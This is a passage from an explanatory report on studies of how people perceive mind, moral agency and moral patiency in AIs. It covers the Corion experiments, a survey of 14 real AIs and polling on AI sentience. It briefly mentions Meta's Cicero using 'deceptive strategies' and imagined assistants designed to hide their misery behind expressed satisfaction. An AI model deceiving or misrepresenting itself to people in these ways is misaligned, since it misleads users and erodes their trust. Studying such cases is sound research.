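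| Perceived threat from AIs in general | Small increase in all three experiments | Increase in one experiment, no clear effect in the two larger ones |

In separate experiments that each varied only one feature, autonomy raised ratings of Corion's mind by about 28 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and sentience raised them by about 45. The effects on moral consideration were much smaller. Autonomy raised agreement that AIs deserve decent treatment by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Sentience raised it by about 0.3, just short of statistical significance. Sentience had a stronger effect than autonomy in the two larger experiments, but it never explained more than about 4% of the variation in moral consideration.

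The effects are probably small partly because the team measured attitudes towards AIs in general. Reading that one imaginary assistant enjoys a breeze gives people little reason to think that AIs in general deserve respect. Questions about how people should treat Corion might have produced larger effects.

It is also hard to change people's view of one of the two features without changing their view of the other. When participants read only that Corion was sentient, they rated it as much more autonomous, and when they read only that it was autonomous, they rated it as more sentient. This may be why the two effects didn't simply add together. In the largest experiment, participants who read that Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient showed the least moral consideration for AIs, but those who read that it was both didn't reliably show more than those who read that it was just one.

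### Do people reward goodwill because AIs seem threatening?

Four of the five strongest features in the conjoint experiment were what Ladak and colleagues call *prosocial*, meaning that they show goodwill to others: acting on moral judgments, expressing emotions, recognizing emotions and cooperating. Mind perception research would lead one to expect signs of feeling to matter most instead. Ladak and colleagues' explanation is that people see AIs as a threat to their resources, identity and even survival, and so give AIs moral consideration only to the extent that the AIs seem to mean well.

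The experiment didn't measure threat, so this explanation is a guess made after the fact. In the preprint, Ladak and colleagues explained the same results without appealing to threat. They argued that people care about AIs to the extent that AIs seem human in mind, body and behaviour, and that people regard warmth and emotion as central to human nature. The 20 people who explained their choices offer a little support for this, since almost half said they had picked AIs with features that made them seem more human.

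The preprint contains two tests relevant to threat. One was whether too much of a feature puts people off. If strong emotions or a very human-like body make people uneasy about an AI, the step to the highest level of that feature should add less to how wrong harming the AI seems than the step before it. In general, the two steps added about the same amount. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the descriptions may have been too abstract to unsettle anyone.

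The team also tested whether the effect of each feature depends on the others. If people reward goodwill because they feel threatened, goodwill should matter more in an AI that acts without human control than in one under full human control. The team compared AIs with high and low autonomy and found no systematic differences of this kind. This counts against the threat explanation, although interactions are harder to detect than simple effects.

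In the Corion experiments, autonomy made people see AIs as more threatening, as the explanation would suggest, but it also increased moral consideration. So feeling more threatened by AIs doesn't necessarily make people care less about them. However, the team didn't vary whether Corion meant well, and they asked about threat from AIs in general.

People may care more about anyone who behaves well. The preprint cites research showing that people give less moral consideration to harmful beings and put criminals outside their moral circles, much like the white supremacist in Wilks's example. If goodwill matters just as much when people judge humans, its effect needs no explanation specific to AI. The conjoint experiment can't test this because it had no human or animal comparison.

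Which features count as prosocial also matters. An AI that expresses rage shows emotion but not goodwill, and expressing emotions is the clearest sign of feeling among the features. If emotion expression is evidence of a mind, then mind perception research predicts one of the two strongest effects. The result for damage avoidance is harder to explain with that research, because avoiding damage might suggest that an AI can feel pain, yet it had only about half the effect of emotion expression.

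The evidence that people respond to goodwill is much stronger than the evidence that threat explains why. A more direct test would describe the same AI as either powerful or weak and either friendly or hostile, and do the same for a human. If threat is the reason, friendliness should matter most when the AI is powerful, and more for AIs than for humans.

### Designing AIs that prompt the right reactions

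Designers can use these effects, whatever their cause, to make people care more or less about an AI. Ladak and colleagues discuss a proposal by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza about when designers should do so.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Garza describe ASIMO, a small humanoid robot that Schwitzgebel saw at Disneyland. He found it so cute that he would have been very reluctant to shoot it, even though he assumed it was no more conscious than a laptop. They imagine that ASIMO and a human stranger fall off a ship, and the robot's cries for help are so convincing that a passenger saves it while the stranger drowns. People could also make the opposite mistake and neglect an AI with a mind like a human's because it looks like a plain box.

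Their solution is the *Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, under which an AI's design should prompt emotional reactions that fit its true moral standing. In Sentience Institute's *Eric Schwitzgebel on user perception of the moral status of AI* (2024), Schwitzgebel explained that under the policy, companies shouldn't put a sentient machine in a bland box that nobody could feel anything for, or make a non-sentient one so appealing that users sacrifice too much for it.

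Ladak and colleagues apply their results to this policy. If engineers ever build a sentient AI, they could consider giving it a human-like body and prosocial behaviour to help people see that it matters morally. If an AI has no moral standing, the same features could lead people to waste resources on it or feel distressing obligations towards it.

A design can win people's concern for an AI without giving them an accurate picture of it. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) imagine sentient digital assistants that want rest but are designed to express satisfaction at working 168 hours a week. Such an assistant would score well on cooperation and emotion expression, and its users might grow fond of it without learning that it was miserable. Schwitzgebel and Sebo therefore want designs to prompt the right kind of reaction as well as the right amount.

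The policy also requires designers to know, at least roughly, what moral standing an AI has. Schwitzgebel and Sebo point out that experts may disagree about this, and ask whether a design could prompt reactions that reflect the uncertainty. Designers can use the conjoint experiment to help make people care more or less about an AI, but not to work out how much people should care.

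## How people see real AI systems

The conjoint experiment and the Corion experiments used imaginary AIs. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), by Ladak and colleagues with Wilks as second author, reports a survey about 14 real AIs and compares the answers with ratings of humans, animals and objects. Earlier studies mostly covered a handful of AIs, or "AI" in general, and many came before modern chatbots.

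### Fourteen AIs and twelve other entities

The team recruited US residents through Prolific to match the national population on age, sex and ethnicity. Of the 1,108 people who finished the survey, 975 passed all four attention checks.

The AIs included three chatbots (ChatGPT, the companion Replika and the mental health app Wysa) and four robots (the vacuum cleaner Roomba, the four-legged industrial machine Spot, the humanoid Sophia and the puppy Jennie). Two more were game-playing programs: AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, and Cicero, which Meta built for Diplomacy, a strategy game that depends on negotiation. The remaining five were Alexa, Siri, the image generator DALL-E, the task-performing program AgentGPT and Tesla's Full Self-Driving car. For comparison, the team added an adult human, a toddler, a chimpanzee, a cat, a chicken, a crab, an ant, a corporation, a river, a hard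 drive, a rock and a plate.

Each participant saw a random 13 of the 26 entities, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered eight questions about each one on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("a great deal"). The team averaged the answers in pairs:

| Measure | What the two questions asked |
|---|---|
| Mental agency | Whether it can plan and work towards goals; whether it can control itself |
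| Experience | Whether it can feel pain; whether it can feel pleasure |
| Moral agency | How wrong it would be for it to harm a person; whether it would deserve moral responsibility for a bad outcome |
| Moral patiency | How wrong it would be for someone to harm it; whether it deserves moral concern |

### Where the AIs fell

| Average rating | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
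|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental agency | Rock, 4.01 | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Plate, 3.64 | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9.33 | Roomba, 23.20 | Full Self-Driving car, 54.58 | 94.28 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 11.74 | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | 95.39 |

On mental agency, all the AIs scored above the rock and the hard drive, and far below the chimpanzee and the corporation. Cicero's score didn't differ reliably from a toddler's or a chicken's, but every AI scored below the ant. People apparently credit ants with more planning and self-control than chickens. The descriptions may have contributed to this, since the one for ants included building nests and defending a colony, while the one for chickens included laying eggs.

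The AIs varied much less on experience. Even Jennie scored far below an ant and slightly below a corporation.

Participants rated the AIs higher on moral patiency than the rock, but lower than the ant, the corporation, the chimpanzee and the river. The river doesn't fit easily with mind perception theory, because participants thought it had almost no mind but still gave it a high score for moral patiency. This suggests that people can think it wrong to harm something that they don't believe can feel.

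People rated ChatGPT near the middle of the AIs on mental agency. On experience, its rating was statistically indistinguishable from those of a rock and a hard drive. They rated its moral agency about the same as a cat's. On moral patiency, they rated it a little above Alexa, Siri and the two game-playing programs, a little below Jennie, Sophia, Spot and the car, and far below an ant.

### Seeming capable and seeming to matter

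Ladak and colleagues then tested whether people who perceive more of a mind in an AI also give it more moral patiency. They fitted a regression to the ratings of the 14 AIs, which gives roughly this formula:

moral patiency ≈ 17.2 + 0.20 × mental agency + 0.43 × experience

If two people rate the same AI and one gives it 10 more points for experience, the formula predicts that this person will also give it 4.3 more points for moral patiency. Ten more points for mental agency predict only 2 more. Experience is therefore more than twice as strongly linked to moral patiency as mental agency is, much as mind perception theory predicts. But the two together explain only about 18% of the variation in moral patiency, and a correlation can't show that seeing feelings in an AI causes people to care about it.

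People can see an AI as highly capable without thinking it matters much morally. They rated Cicero highest of any AI on mental agency but among the lowest on moral patiency, while they rated Jennie lowest on mental agency and highest on moral patiency. Jennie may matter more to people because she seems to feel more.

The formula suggests that this explains very little of the gap, though. Cicero's 17.6-point lead in mental agency adds about 3.5 points of moral patiency. No AI scored below Roomba's 4.86 for experience, so Jennie's lead there is at most 12 points, which adds at most 5.2 points of moral patiency. Based on perceived mind alone, Jennie should therefore score less than 2 points above Cicero. The actual gap was at least half a standard deviation, which is much more than 2 points on a 100-point scale.

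Something other than perceived mind must explain the difference. Ladak and colleagues point out that the four AIs with the most moral patiency (Jennie, Sophia, Spot and the car) all have physical bodies, which fits the effect of body type in the conjoint experiment. But Roomba also has a body, and it came last. Jennie's looks probably matter more, since it is a lifelike puppy that responds to touch. Cicero was also described as using "deceptive strategies", which probably lowered its rating if people give more consideration to AIs that show goodwill.

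The team also ran an exploratory analysis of all 26 entities to see whether perceived mind and moral ratings are linked in the same way for AIs as for the other entities. The table shows how many points each moral rating rises for every 10-point rise in perceived mind.

| Link | AIs | Other entities |
|---|---|---|
| Experience to moral patiency | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Mental agency to moral patiency | 2.5 | 1.3 |
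| Mental agency to moral agency | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Experience to moral agency | 1.0 | −0.1 |

Experience matters somewhat more for AIs than for animals. Ladak and colleagues suggest that experience, which people think AIs lack, may be especially important for whether people see AIs as moral beings at all. This may be right, but almost all the AIs scored near the bottom of the experience scale and almost all the animals near the top. If differences in experience matter more at the bottom of the scale than at the top, the same pattern would appear even if people judged AIs and animals in the same way.

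AIs also start from a lower baseline of moral patiency. The analysis predicts a moral patiency of about 27 for an AI that scores 30 on mental agency and 10 on experience, and about 41 for another entity with the same scores. This looks like substratism, but the river makes the comparison harder to interpret because it raises the average for entities with little perceived mind. Newer work may provide better evidence. According to the June 2026 *Digital Minds Newsletter*, Ladak and others have developed and validated a substratism scale over five studies, and it predicts whether people put humans before AIs in moral dilemmas and in decisions about charity.

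### Who takes the blame when an AI causes harm

The AIs differed most on moral agency. The Full Self-Driving car scored about as high as a chimpanzee, which had the third-highest score of all 26 entities, after the adult human and the corporation. Wysa, Sophia and Replika came next among the AIs and scored above every animal except the chimpanzee. Cicero scored above only Roomba and AlphaZero, despite its perceived planning ability.

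Ladak and colleagues offer three possible explanations. People may hold AIs to a higher standard when more is at stake, since the car could kill someone and a bad mental health chatbot could do serious psychological damage. People may also look for someone to blame when nobody could have predicted what a system would do, and settle on whatever was closest to the harm. Or they may dislike machines making moral decisions and scrutinise the ones that do.

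The first explanation could also point to a problem with the measure. One of the two questions asked how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person. Participants may have pictured a car crash for the Tesla and a bruised ankle for the Roomba, and rated how bad the harm was. If so, part of the car's score reflects how dangerous it is rather than whether people see it as a moral agent.

The team worries that if people hold the car responsible, they may blame its builders or operators less. An AI's behaviour is complex and its real abilities are often unclear, which makes it easier for a company to blame the machine. Ladak and colleagues advise designers not to make AIs too human-like where mistakes could seriously hurt someone. They also want companies to be clear about what a system can do, and to document what they don't understand about it and any uncertainty about who would be responsible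 for harm.

The survey gives some reason to take this seriously but doesn't show that it happens. Participants never divided blame between Tesla, the driver and the car, so someone could hold all three fully responsible. They also gave the corporation much more moral agency than any AI, so they don't think of companies as blameless. The two questions can't fully separate judgments about an AI from judgments about its makers, although a supplementary analysis suggested this was unlikely to explain the results.

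The same worry has since come up in politics and the press. As Will and colleagues report, Thomas Rid argued in *The Washington Post* that AI companies risk eroding accountability when they describe their own software as a moral agent. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a new legal category of "non-human corporation" that AI agents would run, which critics in Argentina said could create "programmed impunity". The survey had also found a similarity between AIs and corporations, as people saw both as having more mental agency than experience and more moral agency than moral patiency. Ladak and colleagues had wondered whether people would see AIs more and more like corporations as the technology advanced.

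### Brief descriptions of older systems

Participants rated most of these AIs from a picture and two sentences, and many had never heard of some of them. Using an AI might change people's minds. The survey paper cites an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both mental agency and experience after seeing three short prompts and its replies. In 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins talked to Anthropic's chatbot Claude for three days and then declared that it was conscious. But heavy use doesn't always have this effect. Will and colleagues describe a study of highly engaged ChatGPT and Replika users, who often became deeply attached to the chatbots but resisted seeing them as fully human-like.

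Each measure also had only two questions, which left a lot out. For example, the moral agency questions didn't cover praise or punishment. All the participants lived in the United States, and attitudes to AI differ between cultures.

Recruiting participants through Prolific may have lowered the scores. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared 1,510 Americans from Prolific with 1,099 from a more representative panel run by the polling company Ipsos. The Prolific group had less moral concern for AIs and averaged about 5 points lower on perceiving minds in them (40.6 compared with 45.6). Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained almost none of the gap in moral concern, so researchers can't easily correct for it. ChatGPT would still score far below an ant on experience if its score were 5 points higher.

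AIs have also changed since the survey, which described ChatGPT as a chatbot that can answer questions and AgentGPT as a program that breaks instructions into subtasks. By June 2026, according to the Anthropic Institute, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's systems. People who read a description of that work might attribute more mental agency to today's AIs, but it is less clear that they would attribute more experience to them.

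People are also more familiar with AI now. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that about half of US adults use chatbots, substantially more than in summer 2024, and roughly a quarter use them daily. In the survey of 26 entities, people who were more familiar with AI rated AIs slightly higher in moral patiency, by about 1.8 points for each step on the familiarity scale. If familiarity is the cause, wider use might raise the ratings a little.

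### Do people think any AI is sentient?

The Sentience Institute also asks about this in its national survey, Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) covers waves from November and December 2021 and from April and May 2023, plus a supplement from May to July 2023. The supplement, first described in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), included questions about ChatGPT in particular.

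When the institute asked people whether any existing AI was sentient, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% said they didn't know. About 10% thought ChatGPT was sentient.

One American in ten thinks ChatGPT is sentient, even though the average American rates it like a rock. Both findings can be true because a minority who believe ChatGPT has feelings may barely raise the average. If 10% of people gave ChatGPT 50 out of 100 for experience and everyone else gave it zero, the average would be 5, only slightly above the plate's 3.64.

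Belief in sentient AI doesn't seem to have spread much since then. In the Ipsos sample from November and December 2024, 17% said sentient AIs exist, 45% said they don't and 38% weren't sure. The margin of error is a little over 2 points, so this is about the same as before, even though perceptions of mind and moral concern had both risen between 2021 and 2023. Pauketat noted in January 2026 that the institute had run another wave in 2025.

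More recent work gives a mixed picture, mostly because the questions differ:

- **Consciousness in language models:** *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a review, sees a growing public readiness to attribute consciousness to AIs. It cites a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most Americans gave language models at least *some* possibility of being conscious. That is a much lower bar than saying yes to whether an AI is sentient.
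- **Public and practitioners:** In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), published in November, about half of respondents strongly rejected the idea that AI models are or will become capable of thought and consciousness. Practitioners were less sure about the future. Only 42% of them strongly rejected the claim that AIs will ever need protections like human rights, and about 20% agreed with it at least somewhat.
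- **Academics:** Will and colleagues report that around half of 553 academics attributed some degree of consciousness to current language models. Their belief systems predicted this much better than their technical knowledge did.
- **Public priorities:** In a Clearer Thinking study of 403 Americans, also in the newsletter, AI suffering came last of 16 concerns about AI by a wide margin.

People are also split on whether an AI could ever be sentient. In the 2024 Ipsos sample, 35% said it was possible, 25% said it wasn't and 40% weren't sure. In the PRISM interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Ladak's co-author Lucius Caviola said that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible in principle.

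Opinion has moved more clearly on banning the development of sentient AI, with support rising from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. A ban could appeal both to people who want to prevent AIs from suffering and to people who are afraid of them. Fear is probably the more common reason, since AI suffering ranks so low among the public's concerns.
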